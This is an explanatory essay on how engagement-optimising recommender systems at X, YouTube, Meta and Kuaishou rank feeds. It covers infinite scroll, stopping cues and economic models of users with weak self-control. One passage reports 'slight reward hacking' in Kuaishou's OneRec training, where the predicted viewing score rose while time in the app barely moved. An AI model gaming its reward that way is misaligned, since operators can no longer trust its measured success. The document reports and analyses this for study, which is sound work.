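# Engagement-Optimising Recommender Systems and Users' Ability to Stop

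## Recommender systems, engagement and the decision to stop

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large for anyone to look through. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram use such systems to choose the next video or post, and Netflix uses one to arrange its home screen. The large platforms order items mostly by predicting what the user will do. Models estimate how likely the user is to watch, tap or share each candidate item, and the software combines these estimates into a score that determines the item's rank. The resulting stream of items is called a personalised feed.

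Billions of people use apps built around such feeds. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), though that total includes people who only send messages on WhatsApp or Messenger. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff et al., 2021) cites a 2018 figure that attributes more than 70% of YouTube viewing time to recommendations.

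Engagement is measured behaviour that a firm optimises for, such as watch time, likes, shares and return visits. Much of it is measured in sessions, which are continuous periods of use from opening the app to leaving it. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, list the usual measures as time on task, click-through rates, traffic and session duration. Firms raise these through A/B testing, in which they give two versions of the product to different groups of users and keep the one with the better results. None of these measures records whether users were later glad they had spent the time.

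Advertising is the main reason firms want more engagement. Longer sessions leave room for more adverts and produce more data about the user, which makes each advert easier to target. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports advertising revenue of $59.4 billion out of a total of $60.8 billion. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said two things drive revenue, engaging experiences and Meta's effectiveness at making money from that engagement. The number of adverts shown had risen 14% in a year, partly because people used the apps more, and the average price per advert had risen 12%. Subscription firms have a weaker version of the same motive, since a customer who rarely watches may well cancel. Reed Hastings, when he ran Netflix, counted Snapchat, YouTube and sleep among its competitors.

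### The magazine and the feed

A reader who finishes a magazine has to decide what to do next, even if it is only to pick up another one. A phone feed loads more posts as the reader nears the last one, so the reader may never have to decide whether to continue unless something interrupts, such as the train arriving or the battery dying.

A stopping cue is a feature of a situation that prompts a person to decide whether to continue, such as the back cover of a book or magazine. Infinite scroll removes this kind of cue by loading more items for as long as the user scrolls. Autoplay has much the same effect at the end of an episode, because it plays the next item without any action by the user.

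Adam Alter, a professor of business and psychology at New York University, did much to spread the term. In his 2017 talk *Why Our Screens Make Us Less Happy*, he said that newspapers, book chapters and weekly television programmes used to supply such cues, and called today's feeds "bottomless". In NYU Stern's *Insights from Professor Adam Alter's book, "Irresistible," are cited* (2020), he says people run on autopilot until something in their heads or their surroundings prompts them to move on. Infinite scroll removes a cue from the surroundings but does not affect internal cues such as boredom and tiredness. A recommender that finds a better next item could postpone the boredom, even in an app that still had pages.

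Experiments on food tested a similar idea before anyone applied it to phones. In *Bottomless bowls*, Wansink and colleagues (2005) served soup to 54 people, some of whom had bowls that slowly and imperceptibly refilled. Lopez and colleagues ran a preregistered replication in 2024. People with refilling bowls ate 32% more, a difference of slightly under half a standard deviation, according to FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

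Research on packaging addresses self-control more directly. In *The Effect of Partitions on Controlling Consumption* (2008), Cheema and Soman divided chocolates and gambling money into smaller portions. People who were trying to hold back consumed less and took longer to decide, which is consistent with partitions making people stop and think. The effect was smaller among people who were not trying to hold back. It also faded as people got used to the partitions, and Cheema warned in WashU's *Control the urge to splurge* that people get used to snack packs and may start eating more than one at a sitting. If feeds work the same way, removing a stopping cue should matter most to users who want to limit themselves. That assumption is very uncertain, because a feed picks each new item for the user, while the soup in the bowl stays the same.

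### Where infinite scroll came from

The end of a web page gave readers a cue to stop and reconsider, but this was an accident of engineering. In 2005 the designer Bill Scott published a post titled "Death to Paging!", which the Institute of Network Cultures' *The User Condition 02* quotes in a chronology of web interfaces. Scott thought most sites used pages because they were easy to build, handled large sets of data and were the convention. Several people set about removing the cue at nearly the same time.

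Williams (2012), in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)*, claims that he, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago invented infinite scroll at Microsoft after looking through records of image searches in 2005. In ordinary web search, users stayed on the first page of results for about 75% of queries. In image search they did so for 43%, and for 75% of queries they went no further than page eight. Craswell found one user who had gone past page twenty before clicking on a picture of a chocolate cake. The team therefore replaced the pages with an "infinite" scroll, although it stopped at 1,000 images. According to Search Engine Land, a trade publication, Microsoft released the feature on its Live Search engine in March 2006 and withdrew it from web results that September.

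The better-known claimant is Aza Raskin, whose company Humanized built a news reader that added more stories as the user neared the bottom. A link preserved on Pot's weblog dates the company's post about it to 25 April 2006. That July, *No more “more” pages?* (Matt, 2006) introduced the idea on a design weblog and quoted Raskin's colleague Atul Varma. Varma complained that a click to the next page breaks the reader's train of thought and gives people "the opportunity to leave the site", which they often take. Raskin wrote in the comments that the team had learned of Microsoft's version only after making its own.

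Varma's complaint describes the same effect as the theory of stopping cues, but from the viewpoint of someone who wanted readers to stay. Microsoft had reported that users of its version looked at more results than before, and one commenter asked whether that was really the objective. Another thought the pause at the bottom of a page could be useful because it made people consider what they were searching for. Raskin has since adopted a view similar to the critics'. According to the programme's summary of Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he did not see at the time how others would use the design to capture attention. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), a paper on interventions during scrolling, follows earlier research in classing infinite scroll as an attention-capturing "dark pattern", a design that steers people into acting against their own interests.

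The behaviour of the image searchers doesn't fully fit that conclusion. They went past the first page in more than half of their queries and past the eighth in about a quarter, even though they had to click to see each further page. Infinite scroll probably removed an inconvenience for people who search this way.

### Three claims that need separating

Critics of feeds often make three claims together. The usage claim is that people spend longer with a recommender than they would with a cruder way of ordering the same items. The overuse claim is that people use feeds more than they planned or endorse. The mechanism claim is that the recommender, or the interface around it, causes this excess by weakening self-control or removing stopping cues.

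Take a woman who restores old bicycles and opens a video app at nine in the evening. Last year the app showed her whatever was popular, and she left after fifteen minutes. This year its recommender has picked up on the bicycles, and she stays for forty-five. Perhaps she had set aside an hour for this and goes to bed pleased, having learned how to free a seized bearing. Or perhaps she meant to watch one video and be asleep by half past nine, and is annoyed with herself in the morning. The firm's records are identical in the two cases. If nothing but the recommender changed, they support the usage claim, and they cannot settle the overuse claim, because a better match to her tastes lengthens use just as well as a stronger temptation does. (Without last year's fifteen minutes for comparison, the forty-five would not even establish the usage claim.)

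Even if she is annoyed, it is still unclear why she kept watching. Autoplay may have kept her going after she would otherwise have put the phone down, or the recommender may have become good at finding videos she can't resist at night and doesn't value by day. She may also be bad at guessing how long things take, in which case she would have spent too long on a library book too. People overused television even when every channel followed a fixed schedule and no software chose anything for them.

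Meta told investors that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, largely because of better recommendations, and that its largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, had raised the number of sessions by 0.15%. The gains were strongest in reshares and time spent, which Meta called "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". They may be, but the bicycle restorer's forty-five minutes would count as such an indicator in either version of her evening. Chen and colleagues, who are critical of these designs, acknowledge that a design that prolongs engagement can look harmless, or even reflect a user's enjoyment. They argue that too often such designs work only because of the imbalance of power between companies and users. That may also be true, but they compiled a catalogue of designs and so could not test it.

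### Engaging, habit-forming, addictive

An "addictive" recommender system is hard to tell apart from a "merely engaging" one because both would be expected to produce long sessions and frequent returns, which are what platforms measure. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the user wanted, and that varies even for the same person. When Lukoff and colleagues asked 13 YouTube users to help redesign the app, the participants preferred more control when they had come for something specific, such as a recipe, and were content to let the app take over when they had come to relax. The same person can therefore find autoplay useful on one visit and intrusive on another.

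Whether use counts as overuse can also depend on whether it is judged by what the user planned or by what they endorse. Someone who planned to stay ten minutes but stayed an hour for a friend's concert may be delighted, while someone who planned a whole weekend of episodes may regret it by Sunday night.

"Addictive" also covers several conditions with different causes. A self-control problem is a gap between the use a person plans or endorses and the use that follows. One source is temptation, in which a person briefly wants an item more than they value it at other times. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song attribute about a third of social media use to self-control problems. Habit formation means that use today increases use later, and it need not involve a self-control problem. A person who practises the piano daily finds it easier to sit down the next day and is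 happy about it. Self-control problems can also occur without habit formation, as when someone gives in to the same temptation at every party but finds it no harder to resist at the next. The problem is worst when the two combine, because each lapse then strengthens the temptation that leads to the next.

Clinical addiction is a narrower category, a diagnosis that requires both persistent loss of control and serious harm to the person's life. Lukoff and colleagues note that questionnaires on problematic technology use generally ask about both. Someone who scrolls for twenty minutes longer than intended most evenings has a self-control problem by the definition above but is far from meeting the criteria for addiction. Most research on feeds concerns people like this.

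### What each kind of evidence can test

Engineering papers and the platforms' own A/B tests provide good evidence on the usage claim because the tests cover huge numbers of people, but they seldom measure what those people had planned. Economists can use a model to derive the conditions under which a firm that maximises engagement would push users past what they want, but it takes observation to establish whether real users meet those conditions. The theory of performative prediction, which deals with forecasts that change the outcomes they forecast, can explain how a recommender might shape the behaviour it learns from. It cannot be used on its own to estimate how much of the time people spend on a platform results from this effect.

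The natural way to test the overuse claim is to compare people's plans with records of what they did, or to see whether they will accept limits on their own future use. Overuse found this way could have many causes besides the recommender, so researchers need experiments to test whether the recommender contributes to it.

A randomised experiment might assign some participants at random to a feed without autoplay, so that the groups are alike on average in everything except the assignment. Some participants will switch autoplay back on, so researchers often report the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not each person received the treatment. This usually understates the effect on people who leave autoplay off, but it keeps the comparison fair.

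Experiments that replace or weaken the personalised feed directly test the usage claim, and they also test the overuse claim if researchers ask users about their plans or regret. Experiments that restore stopping points come closest to testing the mechanism claim, but a drop in use is still ambiguous because a pause can remind people of their intentions or just irritate them into leaving.

Usage records can show when sessions end and what kind of item came just before, for far more people than a laboratory study could include, but heavy users differ from light users in ways the records miss. Surveys can capture the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions, but respondents may give answers that flatter themselves. When Lukoff and colleagues asked 120 YouTube users what made them feel more and less in control, 28 responses credited the user's own willpower for feeling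 more in control, and only one blamed it for feeling less in control. Company documents and the findings of courts and regulators are good evidence of what firms measured, knew and intended, but they are only as good as the underlying studies and testimony when used to show whether a design overrode anyone's self-control.

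## How predicting the next item lengthens a session

The bicycle restorer's longer viewing session depends on software that picks each next video from millions. Engineering papers and released code are the best evidence of how platforms build this software and for what purpose. Firms write the papers themselves and have little reason to publish their failures. But the papers have to be detailed enough for other engineers to learn from, and in many of them the firms state the objective openly.

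### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new version every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the notes to the May version, X (2026) describes what the software does each time a user requests the feed.

The software first retrieves a shortlist of candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. It finds the rest across the whole platform using a pair of neural networks. One network turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a similar list. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. A post about wheel bearings can therefore reach a bicycle restorer who has never heard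 of its author. Because the search covers the whole platform, the feed hardly ever runs out of new posts, whereas one limited to followed accounts may do so by the evening.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. Removing seen posts makes the feed less tedious, but it also takes away a stopping cue, because familiar posts are one way users can tell they have caught up.

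A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, next predicts what the user will do with each remaining post. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing, watching a video or lingering on the post. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for those four, and adds the results to get the post's ranking score. After lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, it sorts the posts and sends the top ones to the user's phone.

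The app logs what she does next, and platforms use these logs in two ways. First, her latest actions become part of the input for the next request, so the feed can adapt within a single session. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, sends videos in batches of six and takes account of the user's responses to the previous three batches. The second use is slower. Engineers retrain the models on the logs, daily or even continuously, so the models learn partly from behaviour that their own earlier recommendations produced.

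### How the weights settle the order

An invented formula shows how much depends on the weights:

Score = expected watch seconds + 20 × P(like) + 60 × P(share)

P(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the video, so a like predicted with certainty counts as much in the formula as 20 seconds of watching, and a share predicted with certainty counts as much as a minute.

| | Expected watch seconds | P(like) | P(share) | Score |
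|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 30 + 1 + 0.6 = 31.6 |
| Video B | 18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 18 + 4 + 3 = 25 |

Video A ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like B and five times as likely to share it. Tripling the weights on likes and shares would put B first, with a score of 39 to A's 34.8, without changing any of the predictions about the user.

Twitter disclosed some of the weights in its ranking formula in 2023. According to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Replies get large weights partly because they are much rarer than likes, and a rare action needs a large weight to make any difference. But a formula like this gives an angry reply as much weight as a friendly one. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm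 Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

The 2023 formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback such as "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this because it lets users teach the system what they don't want, but warned that platforms change their weights often. X's 2026 notes give no numerical weights. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann calls the new code less transparent than it might seem, because a trained model now controls the selection, replacing explicit rules that anyone could read.

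The form of X's objective is public, but the numbers in it are not. Leaving the app isn't one of the fifteen predicted actions, and the formula doesn't include session length. If the formula lengthens sessions, it does so by making the next post more appealing.

### From watch time to histories of actions

YouTube had a more direct objective a decade ago. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes one model that generated candidates and another that ranked them, the same division X uses now. The second model ranked videos by expected watch time. Ranking by clicks alone would have favoured videos with misleading thumbnails, which many people click on and leave within seconds.

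The engineers obtained this estimate from logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains that they weighted each clicked video by the number of seconds the user watched and gave each unclicked video a weight of 1. If YouTube shows a thumbnail 1,000 times and 20 people click and watch for 300 seconds each, the weighted odds of a click are 6,000 seconds divided by 980 unclicked showings, or about 6.1. The true average is 6 seconds per showing, so the odds are a good estimate of expected watch time as long as clicks are rare. A misleading thumbnail that is also shown 1,000 times and gets 60 clicks of 40 seconds each has three times as many clicks, but its weighted odds are only about 2.6.

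Ranking models in the years that followed relied on thousands of hand-designed features, such as how often a user had clicked on posts about a given topic. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model at Meta that replaced most of these features with the user's raw history. The restorer's history becomes a sequence that alternates items and responses: a bearing video, watched to the end; a pasta video, skipped; a wheel-building video, shared. The model learns to predict the next entry in sequences like hers, much as a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. It retrieves candidates by predicting the next item she will respond well to. To rank a candidate, the software adds it to the end of her history, and the model predicts her response.

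Zhai and colleagues also changed how the transformer weighs past entries. Transformers normally give each past entry a share of attention, and the shares add up to one, which hides how many relevant entries there are. The researchers dropped that constraint because forty bicycle videos are stronger evidence of a taste than two, and because the model has to predict how long someone will watch as well as which item they will prefer.

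In live tests, the new ranking model raised Meta's main engagement event by 12.4% and its main consumption event by 4.4%, compared with a system that hundreds of people had refined over several years. Its accuracy kept improving as Meta used more computing power in training, whereas the older kind of model levelled off. This gives firms a fairly dependable way to improve their predictions. X has made a similar change and says it has removed every hand-designed feature. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) describes a music platform that also adopted the approach, with a model that handles up to 8,192 past events and is trained to predict both the next item and the listener's feedback.

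Later models mostly use longer histories. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor at Meta that takes in 16,000 of a user's past actions. Comparing each action with every earlier one would take about 128 million comparisons per user, so the model makes only a selection of them. In 30-day tests on a video service with billions of users, it raised consumption (measures such as watch time and completed videos) by 4.11%. Likes, comments, shares and similar responses rose by 2% to 8%. These gains were over Meta's previous sequence model, so they came on top of the earlier ones. In October the *TransX Technical Report* (2026) described another model that got 6.02% more clicks per item shown than a production system of Meta's 2024 design.

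### Models that generate the next video

Kuaishou has merged retrieval and ranking into one generative model. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *OneRec* that it raised watch time by 1.6% compared with the existing multi-stage system. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version, which identifies each video by three codes that run from coarse to fine. The model produces these codes one after another, as a chatbot produces words. Its inputs include the user's last 20 interactions, 256 videos she responded to strongly, and a condensed record of up to 100,000 videos from her whole time on the app.

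Kuaishou first trains the model to reproduce items from past logs, then continues training it on live data. In the live stage, engineers discard the half of sessions with the shortest play times and train the model to imitate the rest. This choice of training examples favours long viewing, in addition to any formula that does so.

When a user requests videos, the model generates 512 candidates. In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, the generator alone roughly matched the old system, with time in the app up by 0.01% and likes down by 2%. When a second model picked from the candidates by predicting how well each video would do, time in the app rose by 0.54%, and by 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, a sister app. The generator made the system simpler and cheaper to run, but the extra time came from the second model's choices.

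YouTube's version starts from Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) added codes for videos to Gemini's vocabulary and trained it on watch histories and information about videos, such as titles and speech transcripts. They then trained it to generate the codes of the next video the user clicked, weighting the clicks by a handcrafted reward. The model trains on about 250 million new examples a day. YouTube uses it for retrieval, and other models still do the ranking.

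The new model spread its recommendations much more widely than the competing model. It took 2.6 times as many different long videos to make up 95% of what the new model showed, and 13 times as many Shorts, YouTube's short videos. Someone with a narrow interest, like old bicycles, could therefore take longer to run out of good videos. But viewers watched the long videos it recommended for 28% less time per view, although they finished a larger share of each one. YouTube still launched the model, which suggests the firm doesn't care only about minutes per click.

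### From a better item to a longer session

A simple model shows how better predictions could lengthen a session. Suppose that after each item a user continues with probability *c*, which stays the same all evening. She certainly sees the first item, sees the second with probability *c*, the third with probability *c*², and so on. The expected number of items is

1 + *c* + *c*² + *c*³ + … = 1/(1 − *c*)

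At *c* = 0.95 she sees 20 videos on average, and at *c* = 0.96 she sees 25. She would be unlikely to notice her chance of leaving fall from 5% to 4%, but the lower chance applies after every video, so her average session is a quarter longer.

In real people, *c* varies. They get tired, and the restorer has to be up in the morning. *c* depends on the interface as well as the recommender, since autoplay can raise it even if the videos are no better.

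The gains in published tests are mostly much smaller than 25%. If OneRec's 0.54% gain came entirely from longer sessions, it would correspond to *c* rising from 0.95 to about 0.9503. Kuaishou counts even a 0.1% rise in app time as statistically significant. But platforms release improvements all the time, and the gains compound. Twenty releases that each added 0.5% would add about 10.5% in total if none of the gains faded.

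More time in the app could also come from more sessions rather than longer ones. Ding and colleagues' results help to separate the two. Consumption rose by 4.11%, while the two "top-line" metrics they report rose by 0.217% and 0.037%, which Meta still regards as very large increases. Top-line metrics include visits and daily users. If those were the two reported, people came back only slightly more often, and nearly all of the extra watching came from people watching more per visit.

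A rise in watch time can overstate how much longer people stay in an app, because some of the extra watching may replace other activity there. In the OneRec test on the main Kuaishou app, watch time rose by 1.98% but total time in the app rose by only 0.54%. Unless watching accounts for only about a quarter of the time people spend in the app, they must have cut back on something else, such as reading comments.

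The tests still support the usage claim, and in the TransX test the gains lasted through all five weeks. But each test compares a good recommender with only a slightly better one. Some engineers assume that longer viewing is better for users. *GEMs* (2026), which describes another generative recommender, says its method increases watching time, "thereby improving user experience". That would follow if people always stopped when they wanted to. The papers show what the engineers were trying to increase and that they succeeded, but not whether users were better off.

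### Training for the next visit

A system that predicts the user's next action scores each item by its immediate appeal, so it cannot favour a video that is a little less watchable now but makes the user more likely to return tomorrow. A system trained by reinforcement learning can, because this method uses trial and error to maximise the total reward from a series of decisions, including rewards that arrive much later.

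*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to bring people back sooner. Other models predict eight kinds of behaviour, such as watch time, likes and comments, and the reinforcement learner decides how much each prediction counts in a video's ranking score by giving it a weight between 0 and 4. It sets new weights every time a user requests more videos, so each user's scoring formula changes several times in a session. The system then shows the six videos with the highest scores.

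The system's main objective is to minimise the total time between future sessions, with each gap counting for 5% less than the one before it. This signal is difficult to learn from because it arrives hours or days late, depends on events outside the app, and differs greatly between heavy and light users. The engineers therefore compared each gap with a prediction of its length, and trained separate versions for more and less active users. They also added an immediate reward equal to the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares.

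They compared the result with a common automated method for finding good weights. After about 100 days, users with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Most of these gains took months to appear, so a one-week test would have missed them.

The immediate reward for seconds watched favours staying. The return-time objective rewards coming back soon rather than long sessions as such, so someone who puts the phone down and picks it up again five minutes later does very well by that measure. Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction, which is plausible for people who come back because they enjoyed themselves. But people also come back out of habit, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

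OneRec also uses reinforcement learning, but with a much shorter horizon, because each reward covers a single video and not the rest of the session. For a sample of users, OneRec generates a batch of videos, a reward model scores each one, and training makes OneRec more likely to generate those that score above the batch average. So a recommender can use reinforcement learning without planning for long sessions or return visits. According to *ReAlign* (2026), generative recommenders have borrowed methods like OneRec's from the training of chatbots, where people's judgements of the answers supply the reward. In recommenders, the reward usually comes from engagement.

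Kuaishou's engineers tried rewarding only the predicted probability that a user would view a video properly. Compared with the old system, one version raised watch time by 5.73% and time in the app by 1.82%, but reduced the number of videos viewed by 15.49%. Most of that fall also occurred without reinforcement learning. People were watching fewer videos for longer, so counting items, as in the simple model, would have wrongly suggested that they were spending less time in the app. According to the report, more viewing time does not necessarily mean a high-quality recommendation.

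It also reports "slight reward hacking", which means that training raised the score without much improving what the score was supposed to measure. One change to the training raised the predicted viewing probability by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%. Kuaishou now uses a reward that combines predictions of several actions. With that reward, watch time, time in the app and the number of videos viewed each rose by less than 1%. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using real users' feedback as the reward, adjusted so that videos don't score higher merely for being long. Its main result is still an increase in time in the app, of 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite.

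### Asking users whether it was worth it

Platforms can also survey a small sample of users about what they thought of an item, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add that prediction to the ranking score as a correction. In the invented formula, this could mean adding 40 × P(user says it was worth the time). If that probability is 0.2 for video A and 0.6 for video B, A's score rises by 8 to 39.6 and B's rises by 24 to 49, so B now ranks first.

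B overtakes A only if the weight on the survey answer exceeds 16.5. At a weight of 10, A still scores higher, at 33.6 to 31. A firm using that weight could truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction and still show this user the same video first.

Real platforms disclose little about the weights they use. He and colleagues say that YouTube selects training examples for its new model using signals of both engagement and satisfaction, but they don't disclose the balance between them. In live tests, adding the model's recommendations raised YouTube's satisfaction measure by 0.06% and views by 0.80% for long videos, and raised both by 0.39% for Shorts. These results show that YouTube tracks satisfaction separately from views and that satisfaction did not fall as views rose. They don't show that YouTube puts views first, because the two measures may not be on comparable scales.

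None of the fifteen actions that X predicts is a survey answer. The closest is "not interested", which records only the complaints that users bother to make. All eight predictions in Cai and colleagues' system are also of behaviour. Zhai and colleagues suggest that sequence models could link long-term outcomes to the individual recommendations that led to them, which might reduce clickbait. Whether this helps depends on which long-term outcome a firm chooses, and in 2023 Kuaishou chose how soon people return.

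Even a heavily weighted survey could miss the problem if its questions cover one video at a time. The restorer might say that each of her twenty videos was worth watching and still wish she had gone to bed after the third. A platform would have to ask her about the whole evening, preferably the next morning, to detect this regret.

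## Economic models of optimising engagement for users with weak self-control

Training a recommender on watch time or likes assumes that what people do shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. This assumption fails for someone who keeps watching but later wishes she had stopped. Several groups of researchers have modelled such users mathematically to work out how they fare when a platform maximises engagement.

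*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a platform that aims only to make its users happy. The platform can measure how long they stay but not how much they benefit, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users. A party host makes the same mistake by refilling a bowl of crisps when the guest who emptied it wanted it moved out of reach. Because the model leaves out profit, any harm to users comes from the platform misreading what they want.

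### An impulsive system and a reflective one

The user in this model has an impulsive system, called system 1, and a reflective one, called system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe her situation:

- *v*, the value, is the average benefit of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- *W*, the outside option, is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
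- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective system still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system.

The user's reflective system decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time it expects her to lose to impulse. After each item, her impulsive system reacts first. If the item appealed to that system, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective system decides, and she leaves if it is sated.

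A session therefore has two phases. In the first she still wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second she has had enough but can leave only when an item fails to appeal to impulse. It lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Adding the phases gives

Expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

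If the expected value is negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose the bicycle restorer could open a feed of repair tutorials or a feed of crash clips. Every video lasts a minute, *v* is 2, and *W* is 1.

| | Span *q* | Moreishness *p* | Minutes she wants | Minutes past that | Total | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair tutorials | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Crash clips | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 − 9 = −7 |

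The firm would record an average of 11 minutes for both feeds. The spread of session lengths would also be the same, because swapping *p* and *q* does not change it. More data on session length would not help the firm tell the tutorials from the clips.

In this model, she has the losing session only if she misjudges the feed, perhaps because it has changed since her last visit. With accurate expectations, she would never open it. A friend's link could also take her to the crash clips, but she would then leave at the first chance. So people who know what to expect can overuse an app in this model, but they still gain from the visit as a whole.

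### When longer sessions leave users worse off

Suppose the platform can change only how moreish its videos are (*p*), with *v* fixed at 2, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.5. With no moreishness, she watches two videos on average and gains 2. At *p* = 0.5, she watches three and gains 1. Engagement peaks at *p* = 2/3, where she watches four and gains nothing. The platform sees her sessions grow steadily longer until *p* passes that point, when she suddenly stops opening the app, or goes "cold turkey".

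Moreish videos may also be better. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in *p* also adds 0.2 to *v*. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens her session from two videos to three and raises her gain from 2 to 3. Beyond that her gain shrinks, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.84 and she is watching 7.4 videos. Raising engagement therefore helps her at first and harms her later, but the platform can't tell from session lengths when the harm begins.

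Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur even when users have no trouble stopping. Suppose *p* is zero and the restorer can learn a repair from a concise series (*q* = 0.5, *v* = 3) or a padded one (*q* = 0.8, *v* = 1.5). The padded series keeps her watching for five videos instead of two, but her gain falls from 4 to 2.5. More self-control would not help her, because she has to watch the padding to learn the repair.

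They also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best outcome available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The dispute about real feeds is largely over whether they meet those conditions, and the paper contains no data on that. The model also measures consumption in videos rather than minutes, whereas Bao's model of temptation deals with video length.

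Interface design changes the same numbers in the model. Autoplay raises *p* because it makes the reflective system less likely to regain control. A suggested break acts like an item that has no moreishness and little value, and it leaves her appetite for videos intact. If breaks replaced one crash clip in ten, her average session would fall from 11 items to about 6.5, and her loss would shrink from 7 to about 2.5. The same breaks among the tutorials would lengthen her average session to about 12 items and reduce her gain from 9 to about 8. The model therefore predicts that restoring stopping cues will cut use sharply where content is moreish and have little effect elsewhere.

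A menu of thumbnails interrupts the impulsive system by making the user choose, but each thumbnail is also a new temptation. If each has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive choice, ten have a 65% chance of triggering at least one. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a platform maximising engagement would usually show more options than is best for the user, though they also construct a case where it would show too few.

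### Recommending around temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, design a recommender for users like these. They give each item an enrichment, which is its real value to a particular user, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user compares the recommended items with whatever else she could be doing and picks the option with the highest choice score:

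Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low λ means that temptation mostly decides. These invented numbers use a λ of 0.25:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallurgy lecture | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Cycling documentary | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Crash clips | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Off the platform: gambling | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
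| Off the platform: sleep | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |

If she would otherwise gamble, the platform should recommend the documentary, because she would turn down the lecture and gamble, even though the lecture is the most enriching video. If she would otherwise sleep, the platform should recommend the lecture, because she will turn it down and go to bed. Offering the crash clips alongside the documentary would hurt her in both cases, since she would pick the clips. Under revealed preference, an extra option can't do this kind of harm, because a user who didn't want it would ignore it.

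Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy over many rounds is "locally greedy", meaning that in each round the platform recommends the item that gives the user the most expected enrichment in that round, averaged over the alternatives she might have. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative she has at the moment, and that it wants her to be well off even when she is elsewhere. A firm that sells adverts would lose revenue by acting on that second assumption, for example when she sleeps instead of using the platform.

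Real platforms can't observe enrichment, so the researchers estimate it from clicks and ratings. They assume that people reflect more when they rate an item than when they choose one, so enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices. A video with many clicks and poor ratings then looks tempting but unenriching. The platform must also know when users chose something else, and it needs surveys to find out how enriching those alternatives were.

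The weights of enrichment and temptation in ratings and choices are hard to estimate. Suppose a video scores 6 in ratings and 4 in choices. If ratings depend only on enrichment, and choices depend equally on enrichment and temptation, the video's enrichment is 6 and its temptation is 2. If enrichment instead has a weight of 0.75 in ratings and 0.25 in choices, with temptation making up the rest, the same scores imply an enrichment of 7 and a temptation of 3. Choosing between such answers requires further assumptions about how tastes vary.

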